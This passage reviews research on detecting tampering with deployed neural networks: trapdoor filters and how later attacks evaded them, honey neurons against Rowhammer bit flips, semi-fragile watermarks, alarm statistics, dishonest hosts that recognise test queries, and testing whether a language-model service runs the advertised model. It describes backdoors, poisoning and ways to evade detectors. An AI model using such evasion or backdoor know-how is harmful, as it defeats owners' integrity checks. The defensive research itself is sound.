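With a false alarm rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate fell to 88.3%. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by at most about one percentage point. Training on the traffic signs and faces took 30 passes through the data instead of 20, while the other two datasets needed no extra passes. The owner also needs enough trapdoored examples, since detection failed in the traffic-sign network when they numbered less than 3% of the clean ones.

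The trapdoor filter averaged 97% or 98% detection on each dataset, while three earlier detectors averaged between 78% and 97%. When the CW attack was set to produce high confidence in the wrong label, LID, one of the earlier detectors, caught fewer than 2% of its examples, while the trapdoor filter caught at least 97%. This is probably because a search for high confidence is more likely to follow the strong shortcut the trapdoor provides.

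Removing the trapdoor from a copy of the network did not help the attacker much. Shan and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the trapdoor and retrained a copy until the pattern had almost no effect. The filter missed most adversarial examples made on this copy, but at most 6.7% of them fooled the protected network. Examples made on the network before the trapdoor was planted fooled the protected version no more than 3% of the time. Planting the trapdoor had changed the network enough that attacks made on the other versions rarely fooled it.

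They also tried Neural Cleanse, which scans networks for backdoors. It found none of the trapdoors when every label had one, because it looks for a few labels that differ from the rest. This helps a defender hide trapdoors, but an attacker could also hide backdoors from it by planting one for every label.

### Later tests that evaded the filter

These results came from attackers who did not adapt their search to the filter. After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, offered to test the defence with stronger attacks. Shan and colleagues added his results to the version published in 2020 and concluded that his attacks "effectively break" the basic trapdoor.

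Shan and colleagues found in tests on MNIST that an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time with the filter on. They then made the filter compare only a random 5% of the neurons, which the defender could keep changing, and the attacker's success rate fell to 40%. A second attack did not need the signature, and random sampling together with several trapdoors per label reduced its success rate to just under 40%. Planting extra trapdoors helped only slightly. Shan and colleagues described these repairs as preliminary and called for further work.

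In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) attacked the basic version. The filter detected none of his adversarial examples when its threshold was set to a false alarm rate of 10%. Shan and colleagues had reported a probability of at least 0.97 that the filter would rate a random adversarial example from earlier attacks as more suspicious than a random ordinary image. Guessing would give 0.5. Carlini reduced the probability to 0.02, which means the filter almost always rated his adversarial examples as less suspicious than ordinary images.

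Carlini's attack took him two and a half hours from first opening the code. He kept within the original limit on how much an attacker may change an image, and he also broke the defence without knowing the signature. Shan and colleagues had tried the same general kind of attack without success, and Carlini could not explain why their results differed. He did not test the version with random sampling.

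A year later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) ran that test in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacking a CIFAR-10 network whose filter sampled its neurons at random. They assumed the attacker had access to both the network and the filter. At a false alarm rate of 5%, their attack succeeded every time, compared with the 2% success rate originally reported. They sent their examples to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that the examples evaded the filter.

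The attack succeeded even when the filter's threshold was tight enough to reject half of all ordinary images. The success rate was above 99.9% according to the paper's text, but 92% to 93% according to the results table. Either rate is too high for the filter to be useful against an attacker who prepares for it. The filter still works against simpler attacks such as FGSM, whose examples it separated from ordinary images almost perfectly in the same tests.

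No repaired version appears to have withstood a comparable test since. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still repeats the original claims in its entry on the trapdoor model, without mentioning that later attacks broke it.

### What the image trapdoor cannot detect

The filter checks inputs for manipulation, so it can miss altered weights even when it works. If an intruder added the sticker backdoor to the traffic-sign classifier, nothing would make a stop sign with a sticker produce activity similar to the owner's trapdoor, and the filter could accept the image.

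The owner could send the host trapdoored photographs as trigger inputs and check that each still gets its assigned label. But training makes the network give those labels reliably, so the photographs would be closer to a robust watermark than a fragile one.

Other researchers have used the honeypot principle against poisoned training data. *Trap and Replace* (2022) confines a backdoor to the last layers of an image classifier, which the defender then replaces. *Setting the Trap* (2023) uses a decoy to capture backdoors during a language model's training, exploiting how easily the early layers learn poisoned examples. Both methods operate before deployment, so they don't detect later changes to the model.

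### Neurons that attract bit flips

A trapdoor can also protect a network's weights. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes one for networks whose 8-bit weights are stored in memory that an attacker can reach through Rowhammer. An earlier attack of this kind reduced a network to random guessing by flipping 13 of its 1.2 billion bits.

A defender would like to guard only the bits that such an attacker will choose, but these are hard to predict because the attacker ranks bits using a small batch of example data, and a different batch gives a different ranking. Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 image classifier with three different batches, flipping 20 bits each time. No layer received a flip in all three attacks, so guarding any single layer would have missed at least one attack.

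NeuroPots therefore makes some weights more attractive than the rest. The attacker looks for weights where a small change has a large effect on the loss *L*. For the weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, that effect is

∂*L*/∂*w*<sub>ij</sub> = *o*<sub>i</sub> *d*<sub>j</sub>,

where *o*<sub>i</sub> is the output of neuron *i* and *d*<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly the loss depends on the total input to neuron *j*. Doubling the output of neuron *i* doubles this derivative for every weight that leads out of it, if everything else stays the same. Liu and colleagues call a neuron whose output they have enlarged a honey neuron, and the weights leading out of it honey weights.

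The quickest way to make a honey neuron is to multiply a neuron's output by a number γ and divide its honey weights by γ. Suppose a neuron's output is 3 and one of its weights is 40, so that it contributes 120 to the next neuron. With γ = 2, the output becomes 6 and the weight becomes 20, so the contribution stays at 120. But flipping the weight's top bit still changes the weight by 128. That changes the contribution by 3 × 128 = 384 in the ordinary neuron and by 6 × 128 = 768 in the honey neuron, so the flip is twice as damaging and therefore more attractive to an attacker.

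This method requires no retraining, but dividing whole numbers causes rounding errors. Halving a weight of 41 gives 20.5, which the network cannot store as an 8-bit integer, and a large γ may reduce a small weight to zero. A defender with the training data can instead fine-tune the network using a two-term loss. One term keeps the answers accurate, and the other pulls each honey neuron's output towards γ times its original value.

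The defender has to make the bait attractive without making it obvious. Liu and colleagues choose the neurons at random, excluding any that always output zero, and spread them over about ten layers. They keep γ between 1.1 and 3 so that ordinary neurons still have some of the largest outputs. In their tests on ResNet-20, a larger γ caught more flips from most attackers but fewer from one who avoided the neurons with the largest outputs.

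Spreading the honey weights also keeps the bait available to an attacker who has to scatter bit flips across memory. Liu and colleagues assume that a realistic Rowhammer attack can flip only one bit in each page of memory, which is 4 kilobytes in their main tests. In an image network, the weights leading out of a single honey neuron can lie on many different pages, so the attacker can still flip several of them.

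### Checking and restoring the honey weights

While the network runs, the defense adds up the honey weights in small groups and compares the sums with their original values. If a sum has changed, the defense replaces that group with a clean copy from protected memory. The sums cover only the honey weights, while RADAR's checksums cover all the weights. The check can use the multiplication and addition circuits that the network already needs. However, it has no secret key like RADAR's to make it harder for bit flips to cancel out.

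Restoring the honey weights can repair most of the damage even when some flips landed elsewhere. In one attack on VGG-16, an image classifier, 13 flips reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 10.65%. Ten of them had hit honey weights, and restoring those weights raised accuracy to 90.31%. The attacker had chosen each flip for the damage it would add to that of the earlier ones, so once the first few were undone, the remaining flips did little harm.

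Liu and colleagues tested six networks: two for CIFAR-10, three for ImageNet, and one that recognises spoken commands. They ran three attacks 50 times on each network. Two attacks aimed to reduce the network to guessing, one of them limited to one flip per page. The third aimed to make the network confuse one chosen class with another. The check detected the attack in all 900 runs. It also detected every attack in their main tests of attackers who knew the principle of the defence and tried to avoid the bait.

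Recovery was less reliable. Liu and colleagues counted it as successful if accuracy returned to within three percentage points of the original network's. The success rate averaged 90% for each attack without the page limit and 85% for the attack with it. For attackers who tried to avoid the bait, it averaged between 75% and 82%, depending on their strategy. The table shows the results for each network when the defender planted the honey neurons without retraining.

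| Network | Accuracy before / after planting | Recovery with one flip per page | Lowest recovery when attackers avoid the bait | Added running time | Added storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 90.34% / 90.24% | 90% | 70% | 9.7% | 1.3% |
| VGG-16 | 92.07% / 91.82% | 92% | 86% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| AlexNet | 57.47% / 56.04% | 84% | 78% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.56% / 71.05% | 86% | 64% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
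| MobileNet-V2 | 71.89% / 69.96% | 78% | 74% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| WideResNet-28 | 97.73% / 97.12% | 82% | 72% | 4.5% | 0.9% |

MobileNet-V2 had the lowest recovery rate under the page limit. Planting the honey neurons had already lowered its accuracy by 1.93 percentage points, so a recovery counted as a failure if it left accuracy more than about one point lower still. An owner who cares about accuracy may object more to that permanent loss than to the extra running time.

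Planting honey neurons makes the check faster. On ResNet-20, the defence monitored 2.8% of the neurons and added 0.11 milliseconds to a computation that took 1.13. With randomly chosen neurons, the defender had to monitor at least half of them to detect more than 90% of attacks, and this added 1.82 milliseconds. Neurons with naturally large outputs were also less effective to monitor than honey neurons, because their outputs were not large for every input.

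### Attackers who avoid the bait

Planting honey neurons makes a network easier to damage. An attacker limited to one bit flip per page needed an average of 16 flips to reduce the original ResNet-20 to guessing, but only five after planting. For VGG-16, the average fell from 41 to 22. If the check fails or someone turns it off, the network is more vulnerable than an ordinary one.

An attacker who suspects a trap can avoid the most tempting weights, but usually has to flip more bits to do the same damage. On VGG-16, such attackers needed 60 to 80 flips. When they avoided a larger share of the tempting weights, recovery became less likely, but they needed more than ten times as many flips as an attack on the original network. Large numbers of flips are hard to achieve with Rowhammer, and GPUHammer produced only eight. On MobileNet-V2, however, three flips were enough whether or not the attacker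 avoided the tempting weights.

Someone who knows exactly where the honey neurons are can bypass them. To make this harder, Liu and colleagues plant more honey neurons in the most sensitive layers and reduce the outputs of other vulnerable neurons, so that changing those neurons' weights does less damage. An attacker who avoided both groups in ResNet-20 needed 243 bit flips instead of 14. The check on the honey weights would still not detect this attack.

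The tests also covered only attackers who calculate derivatives to choose which bits to flip. Liu and colleagues left other ways of choosing bits to future work, along with attacks that combine bit flips with a trigger in the input. The attackers in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* cannot calculate the derivatives directly, so honey neurons may not attract their flips.

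*Crossfire* (2025), a paper on protecting networks that process graphs, criticises the random choice of honey neurons because it may overlook important neurons or include inactive ones. Liu and colleagues partly avoid the second problem by excluding neurons that never produce an output. A more serious objection is that NeuroPots does not check the other weights, so it cannot certify that a repaired network is back in its original state, and the owner has to test the network again.

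*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) presents a way to train a network so that fewer of its weights can cause serious errors if they change. With the number of honey neurons unchanged, this training doubled the number of bit flips an attacker needed to lower accuracy by ten percentage points. It also reduced the number of honey neurons needed for the same level of protection by 60% to 80%.

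Whether a bit-flip defence works also depends on the software that runs the network. *BitShield* examines networks that a compiler has turned into standalone programs, and finds that defences designed for ordinary machine-learning software cannot protect them, because the compiled programs give an attacker other places to flip bits.

### What the defender has to hide

The image trapdoor and NeuroPots differ in what they attract and what the defender monitors, but both defenses depend on information the attacker should not have.

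| | Image trapdoor, by Shan and colleagues | NeuroPots, by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it attracts | A search for changes to an input | A search for damaging bits in the weights |
| What the defender monitors | Internal activity for every input | Sums of the honey weights |
| What an alarm indicates | A manipulated input | Altered weights |
| What the defender must hide | The signature, the filter and the training data | The positions of the honey neurons, the stored sums and the clean copy |

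Hiding the signature did little to protect the image trapdoor, since Carlini evaded the filter without knowing the signature. The positions of honey neurons were harder to discover. Liu and colleagues let an attacker run up to 100 practice attacks on each of three networks to find neurons that attracted an unusual number of flips. The attacker identified only a small share of the honey neurons, and the check still detected every attack. No independent test of NeuroPots comparable to Carlini's appears to have followed, so this evidence comes mainly from its designers.

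The clean copy needs protection from both reading and writing, because an attacker who read it would learn which weights are bait, and one who changed it could make the repair install his own values. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping it in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its memory separate from the rest of the machine.

This arrangement is meant to catch an attacker who shares the machine with the network. It is not meant to catch a dishonest host, which could skip the check, as it could with RADAR.

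## What a passed or failed check shows

When a check fails, the owner can conclude with more or less confidence that the model has changed. Reading the weights can help the owner work out where and how it changed. Finding out who changed it and whether the change does harm requires other evidence.

### Five questions after an alarm

| Question | If the checker can read the weights | If the checker can only send queries |
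|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed? | Yes, if the digest differs | Probably, but something else may have changed the answers |
| Where? | In a particular block, if the owner kept a digest for each | Unknown |
| How? | Often visible from a comparison with a clean copy | At best a rough guess |
| Who changed it? | Unknown | Unknown, though answers unique to each copy reveal which copy is running |
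| Does it do harm? | Unknown without further tests | Known only for the inputs tested |

A comparison with a clean copy can show how the weights changed. Thousands of new zeros suggest pruning, and weights limited to 256 evenly spaced values suggest quantization to eight bits. A few weights with a flipped top bit suggest an attack on the memory that stores them. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, but the comparison doesn't show whether it also added a backdoor.

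An owner who can only query the model can't reliably tell quantization from pruning by the share of labels that changed. In the tests by Hoque and colleagues, the two changed the labels of similar shares of the SDBF inputs on average, and each average covers both mild and severe versions.

Lao and colleagues train a signature into each copy of a model that can identify the customer who received that copy. The signature doesn't show whether the customer, an employee or an intruder altered the copy, so investigators would need to check access logs for that.

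A changed label on a sensitive input is not harmful in itself, because the owner designed the input so that the model could barely decide between labels, and no ordinary user is likely to send it. To find out whether drivers are at risk, the owner of the traffic-sign classifier would have to retest it on road signs, including signs with possible triggers.

### Alarms without tampering

The simplest false alarm follows a permitted update. If the owner sends the host a new version of the model but forgets to record that version's answers, the next check fails. A check can also fail if the owner has recorded the answers but the host is still moving its servers from the old version to the new one.

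Differences between machines are harder to avoid. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the root cause of numerical differences between systems that run the same model. Different processors and compilers add numbers in different orders, and a network computes so many sums that the differences can accumulate.

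These differences usually don't matter. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that they are harmless when the leading label is well ahead and show only when they change which label leads. Sensitive inputs have a leading label that is barely ahead, so these differences are unusually likely to change it.

In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) demonstrated this with a picture of a shirt. On their own computer, the network labelled the original "Shirt" with 95.59% confidence. They altered the picture slightly until two labels almost tied, then ran it through the same network on several processors. On an AMD processor the network labelled it "Shirt" with 50.00011% confidence, while on two older Intel generations it chose "Coat" with 49.99996%. An owner who had recorded "Shirt" as the expected label would have raised an alarm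 over an untouched model when checking it on those Intel processors.

Schlögl and colleagues were looking for such images on purpose. They wanted to identify the hardware behind a prediction from its label alone, an idea they introduced in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021). With access to all the processors, they succeeded for 70.5% of 400 clothing pictures and 28.25% of 400 CIFAR-10 photographs. An owner is less likely to choose an image so close to a boundary by accident, especially when storing images in ordinary files. Such a file has 256 brightness levels, and the subtlest alterations Schlögl and colleagues made were less than a tenth of the step between levels, so saving the images would have erased them.

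An owner can run each candidate input on several kinds of processor and discard it if the labels differ. This also discards some of the most sensitive inputs. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) reports that later work by Schlögl and others found that results sometimes differ even within one platform, so one test per machine may not be enough.

Comparing probabilities or raw scores instead of labels makes false alarms more likely, unless the owner allows a tolerance. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, the same language model gave different scores on all three systems tested, but only one system chose a different next word.

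White-box checks avoid this problem because they compare stored weights instead of running the model. They can still raise a false alarm if two honest parties compress the same model and get different files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports quantizing one language model on two computers with the same release of the same program. The two computers produced different files for three of the four formats tested.

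The difference came from a compiler setting. One computer combined a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which rounds once instead of twice. This occasionally changed the scale that the program chose for a block of weights. With the setting turned off on both computers, all four formats matched. The change had no measurable effect on the model's quality. A mismatched digest can therefore be evidence of tampering only if the owner knows how the honest file was built or can rule out such differences.

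### Marks that tolerate permitted changes

Semi-fragile watermarks are meant to avoid false alarms by surviving changes that the owner allows. The idea comes from image watermarking. *FaceSigns* (2022) explains that people usually store and send images compressed, so a mark that certifies an image should survive compression but break when someone edits the picture.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, apply this idea to neural networks. Their method leaves the network unchanged and searches for inputs whose labels should survive pruning and quantization but change after an attack. Gao and colleagues give the loss function in their survey:

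loss = *L*(*F*(*X*), *T*) + α √(Σ<sub>i</sub> |*S*<sub>i</sub>(*X*) − *S*<sub>i</sub>(*M*)|²).

*X* is the input under construction, *T* is its intended label, and *F*(*X*) is the network's output. *M* is a natural photograph with the label *T*, and *S*<sub>i</sub> is the network's raw score for label *i*. The first term is small when the network gives *X* the label *T*. The second is small when the scores for *X* resemble those for *M*, and α sets how much this resemblance counts.

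Suppose a natural stop sign scores 8 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit". An input that scores 4.1 and 4.0 is almost on the boundary, and its second term is √(3.9² + 3²), or about 4.9. An input that scores 6 and 2.5 has a second term of 2.5, and fewer changes to the weights would reverse its lead of 3.5.

Gao and colleagues say that the method balances closeness to the boundary against resemblance to natural photographs. But in this example, both terms of the printed formula favour the second input, which is farther from the boundary. Something else must keep *X* near the boundary. Perhaps the search starts from an image with another label and stops soon after the label changes.

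Yuan and colleagues report up to 100% accuracy in detecting malicious tampering and above 75% in tolerating permitted changes. The first figure is a best case and the second a minimum, so together they don't describe a typical check. If the second is the share of permitted changes that pass, up to a quarter of them could still fail the check.

The permitted changes include fine-tuning, which is also a common way to plant a backdoor. A semi-fragile mark therefore has to survive fine-tuning on clean examples but break under fine-tuning on poisoned ones. A list of permitted operations can't separate these cases, because the operation is the same in both.

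In a second paper, *Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (2024), Yuan and colleagues also try to locate the change. They divide the weights into blocks, hash each one, and hide the hashes in the test inputs. They report locating changes with an average accuracy above 99.42%, although Gao and colleagues note that the inputs can't hold much information, which limits how precisely a change can be located. Comparing the hidden hashes with the current weights also requires access to those weights, and an owner with that access could use a separate list of hashes instead.

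### Whether size reveals harm

Tests by Hoque and colleagues suggest that harmful changes are often no larger than harmless ones. On average, quantization and pruning each changed the labels of more ordinary photographs than any of the attacks did. A simpler way to tolerate permitted changes would be to raise an alarm only for large changes, but a threshold high enough to permit average quantization would also have permitted the average attack of every kind.

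Sensitive inputs help distinguish some attacks from quantization, but not all. On average, backdoors changed the labels of more SDBF inputs than quantization did, so a threshold could separate the two averages. Bit flips and attacks targeting a single photograph changed fewer labels than quantization, so they would pass a check that used this threshold. Such attacks change few answers because they are designed to go unnoticed.

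When a checker can read the weights, the size of the change in them is a more promising measure. Liu and Tsai compared deliberate edits with the harmless differences between builds, measuring each change in standard deviations of the surrounding weights. In one common format, a different build changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Randomly placed edits of one quantization step changed a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much.

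They then counted the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Across five pairs of honest builds, the largest share was 0.19%, so they set the alarm threshold there. The alarm caught every model in which they had randomly edited at least 0.2% of the weights. An attacker could still randomly edit about two million of the model's 1.1 billion weights in this format without triggering it. They also measured the largest change to any single weight, which exposed small numbers of large edits.

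Some damaging changes were easy to catch this way. Raising every block's scale by 2% ruined the model and set off the alarm, while raising it by 0.5% went undetected but did little harm. However, Liu and Tsai used targeted edits, each below 0.1 standard deviations, to change the model's answers to two of three test prompts, and none of their measures flagged these edits. After one of them, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

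*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports a clearer separation between tampering and rounding error for a service that fine-tunes models for its clients. Trusted hardware recomputes parts of the work, and the client compares the results with the provider's records. Meaningful tampering, including two published kinds of backdoor, changed the results several orders of magnitude more than rounding errors do. This supports using a tolerance for rounding, but it doesn't help with permitted compression, which changes the weights far more than rounding does. It also doesn't rule out edits designed to stay small.

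If the owner permits only a few specific changes, a more reliable method is to list the permitted versions in advance. Liu and Tsai point out that a checker can accept any file on a short list of honest outputs. An owner who allows quantization to eight bits could make the eight-bit version in advance, record its digest and its answers to the test inputs, and accept only that version or the original. The checker then has to determine only whether the model is a permitted version, without judging whether an unknown change is harmful.

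### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a check has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and that someone has tampered with one deployment in 1,000. Out of 100,000 deployments, 100 are altered and the check catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is right is

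95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%,

or about one in eleven.

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how common tampering is. If an owner has other reasons to think one deployment in ten is altered, they can expect the same check to give 9,500 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so an alarm would be right 91% of the time. If tampering stays at one in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right.

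The owner can also repeat the check after an alarm. If the errors are independent, a second check flags about 90 of the 95 altered deployments and ten of the 999 unaltered ones, which raises the share of correct alarms to 90%. But a false alarm caused by the host's processor will probably recur. A better second step is to run a clean copy on the same kind of hardware, or to ask for access to the weights if the host is not under suspicion.

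Because tampering is rare, most alarms are false and a passed check is reassuring. The check misses five altered deployments and passes 98,901 intact ones, so a pass lowers the probability of tampering from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. This assumes that the 95% sensitivity applies to the attacks that actually occur.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an owner sends 100 randomly chosen photographs and none of their labels has changed. If tampering changes the label of a photograph with probability *p*, the chance of this result is

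(1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>.

If the change rate *p* is 2.95%, the chance that 100 queries all return clean answers is 5%. So if all 100 are clean, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the change rate is below about 3%. For larger numbers of queries, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number sent, so 1,000 clean answers give a limit of about 0.3%.

The limit applies only to inputs of the kind the owner sampled. If none of the photographs could contain a yellow sticker, the result is not evidence for or against the sticker backdoor.

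A low overall change rate can also hide a serious fault in one category. Suppose the owner draws test photographs equally often from 43 types of traffic sign, and the altered classifier gets every stop sign wrong but everything else right. The overall change rate is 1 in 43, or 2.3%. A check of 100 random photographs has a 9.5% chance of including no stop signs and therefore missing the fault. An owner who cares most about stop signs should test a fixed number of them separately.

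A hundred clean answers to sensitive inputs set the same 3% limit, but only for such inputs. They usually react more strongly to tampering, so ordinary photographs are probably changing labels less often. The ratio between the two rates depends on the kind of tampering, so the owner doesn't know which ratio to use. In the tests by Hoque and colleagues, SDBF inputs changed labels about three times as often as ordinary photographs under quantization, but almost 90 times as often when only the last layer was fine-tuned.

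Checking a random sample of weights has a similar limit. Liu and Tsai show that if someone has altered *m* of a model's *N* blocks, a checker who tests *k* of them at random has at most a *km*/*N* chance of finding an altered one. If ResNet18 has 5,400 blocks and an intruder changes one, testing 100 blocks finds it only 1.9% of the time. Because changing very few weights can do damage, a checker with access to the whole file should test all of it.

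### Faults older than the mark

These checks all compare a model with an earlier version of itself, so even the most sensitive one won't detect a backdoor that was already in that version.

Liu and Tsai describe an attacker who prepares a model to behave badly only after quantization. The original could pass a behavioural test, and a third party could then quantize it honestly and still produce a harmful file. Anyone who repeated the quantization would get the same file, so the digests would match. Liu and Tsai could not get published code for such an attack to work on a small language model, but earlier papers they cite report success. To guard against the attack, the owner has to test the quantized version before recording it as the reference.

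### Why sensitive inputs stand out

The calculations for black-box checks assume that the host treats the owner's queries like everyone else's. Hoque and colleagues prove that more sensitive test inputs are, in principle, easier to distinguish from ordinary ones.

Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the input *x* changes its label under a modification drawn at random from a stated collection. Let *F* be the distribution of the owner's test inputs and *G* the distribution of ordinary inputs. The excess sensitivity Δ is the difference between the average values of *s*:

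Δ = E<sub>F</sub>[*s*(*x*)] − E<sub>G</sub>[*s*(*x*)].

The theorem uses two other quantities. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *F* and *G* give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of test inputs that a rule recognises and the share of ordinary inputs that it correctly leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%. The theorem states that

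TV ≥ |Δ| and the best possible balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + |Δ|)/2.

Hoque and colleagues rely on standard results for the proof, but an elementary argument is enough. For any number *t* between 0 and 1, let *A*<sub>t</sub> be the set of inputs for which *s*(*x*) is greater than *t*. By the definition of TV,

*F*(*A*<sub>t</sub>) − *G*(*A*<sub>t</sub>) ≤ TV.

We average both sides over all values of *t*. An input with *s*(*x*) = 0.6 belongs to *A*<sub>t</sub> for exactly 60% of those values, so the average of *F*(*A*<sub>t</sub>) is the average of *s* over the test inputs. Likewise, the average of *G*(*A*<sub>t</sub>) is the average of *s* over the ordinary inputs. The left side therefore becomes Δ, so Δ ≤ TV. Exchanging *F* and *G* gives −Δ ≤ TV, and the two inequalities together prove the first part.

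For the second part, any rule for recognising test inputs singles out some set *A*. Its balanced accuracy is

[*F*(*A*) + 1 − *G*(*A*)]/2.

The largest possible value of *F*(*A*) − *G*(*A*) is TV, so the best rule reaches (1 + TV)/2. Since TV is at least |Δ|, this is at least (1 + |Δ|)/2.

Hoque and colleagues measured an excess sensitivity of 0.387 for IBSF, so the best possible balanced accuracy is at least 69.3%. For the other methods, this lower bound ranges from 52.9% for SSF to 71.1% for SDBF.

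The theorem gives only a minimum for how recognisable the test inputs are, and in practice they were much easier to recognise. Assuming the host knew which method the owner used, Hoque and colleagues could recognise between 96.1% and 100% of the test inputs while wrongly flagging at most 4.8% of ordinary photographs. SSF had the smallest excess sensitivity, yet 99.8% of its inputs were recognisable. Hoque and colleagues attribute much of this to side effects of how the methods make their images, which the theorem doesn't cover.

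A dishonest host that can recognise the owner's queries can make a tampered model appear intact. Against such a host, even with MiSentry, the method that held up best, the owner would need at least 2,589 test inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels. 221 ordinary photographs would be enough.

### What concealment costs

The theorem also limits any attempt to hide the test inputs. If an owner wants no rule to achieve a balanced accuracy above 55%, TV can be at most 0.10, and so can the excess sensitivity. If ordinary photographs change labels 7.1% of the time, the test inputs can then do so at most 17.1% of the time. At that maximum, the average number of queries needed for ten changes would still fall from 141 to about 58. The theorem therefore allows a useful compromise, but finding one has been difficult.

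MiSentry keeps the entropy of the model's prediction within a range. Hoque and colleagues first tried to make its inputs less conspicuous by narrowing that range in steps. They also designed MAZE, a method that keeps the network's internal activity close to what ordinary photographs produce and rejects inputs too near a decision boundary.

The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last column is the share of inputs that escape recognition multiplied by the share that change labels, which assumes the two are independent.

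| Test inputs | Recognised | Labels changed by tampering | Unrecognised and changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiSentry, full entropy range | 95.0% | 26.8% | 1.3% |
| MiSentry, usual range (middle 80%) | 91.0% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| MiSentry, narrowest range (middle 20%) | 72.4% | 17.6% | 4.9% |
| MAZE | 68.4% | 6.9% | 2.2% |

Narrowing MiSentry's range reduced its sensitivity by about a third, but more of the useful queries went unrecognized. Even so, the 4.9% in the last column is below the 7.0% average that Hoque and colleagues measured for ordinary photographs across all nine pairs of networks and datasets. MAZE lost most of the remaining sensitivity and was only slightly better concealed.

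Across the nine pairs, MAZE's inputs changed labels 7.19% of the time, compared with 7.10% for ordinary photographs. For a 95% chance of seeing ten changes, an owner would need 216 MAZE inputs instead of 221 photographs, a saving that hardly justifies the work of making them. The search also failed for 26.2% of the inputs and returned the original photographs. Including these failures made MAZE look better concealed than it was, because the share of recognisable inputs rose from 60.5% to 76.4% when Hoque and colleagues excluded the failed searches.

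Sensitive inputs kept a clear advantage in a few cases where the host had prepared for the wrong method. In the best case, the owner used PublicCheck while the host expected MiSentry, and 66 queries were enough. Keeping the choice of method secret can therefore help, but the owner can't know whether the host has guessed it. Checking with ordinary photographs doesn't depend on that secret, but it takes more queries and has little chance of exposing an attack that changes only a few answers.

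## Checking large language models

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, returns text instead of a label. It can answer the same question differently each time even if nobody has changed its weights, so a checker has to compare many answers.

The checker is often a customer of the service that runs the model. Many companies host the language models they train, and others rent out models whose weights are public. In both cases the customer wants to know whether the service still runs the model it advertises. If the weights are public, the customer can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the service's. For a closed model, the customer usually compares the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

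### Why the answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a raw score *z*<sub>i</sub> for every token it knows, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*</sup>.

The number *T* is called the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "left", with a score of 2, and "right", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "left" 73% of the time. At 0.1 it picks "left" 99.995% of the time, and at zero it should always pick "left".

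Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make two systems produce the same output. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put 100 questions to two open models on their own machines and to commercial services running the same models. The outputs never matched exactly. Rounding differences are a likely cause. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

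Operators usually put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's question, and these also alter the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts on three occasions in 2025. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A digest of the weights would have missed these changes because it doesn't cover the system prompt. Comparing answers can detect such changes but can't distinguish them from changes to the weights.

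### Comparing two collections of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the check as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two collections of samples come from the same distribution. They ask the reference copy and the service to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles by up to 50 tokens. They collect about ten continuations per fragment from each, or 250 from each in total.

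Next, they compare continuations of the same fragment in pairs and count the positions at which both have the same token. The test combines three averages:

*D* = (matches within the reference answers) + (matches within the service's answers) − 2 × (matches between the two).

Suppose the reference copy returns "turn left here" and "turn left now", and the service returns "go straight here" and "go straight now". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the service's two answers. Pairing each reference answer with each service answer gives 1, 0, 0 and 1 matching positions, an average of 0.5. *D* is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

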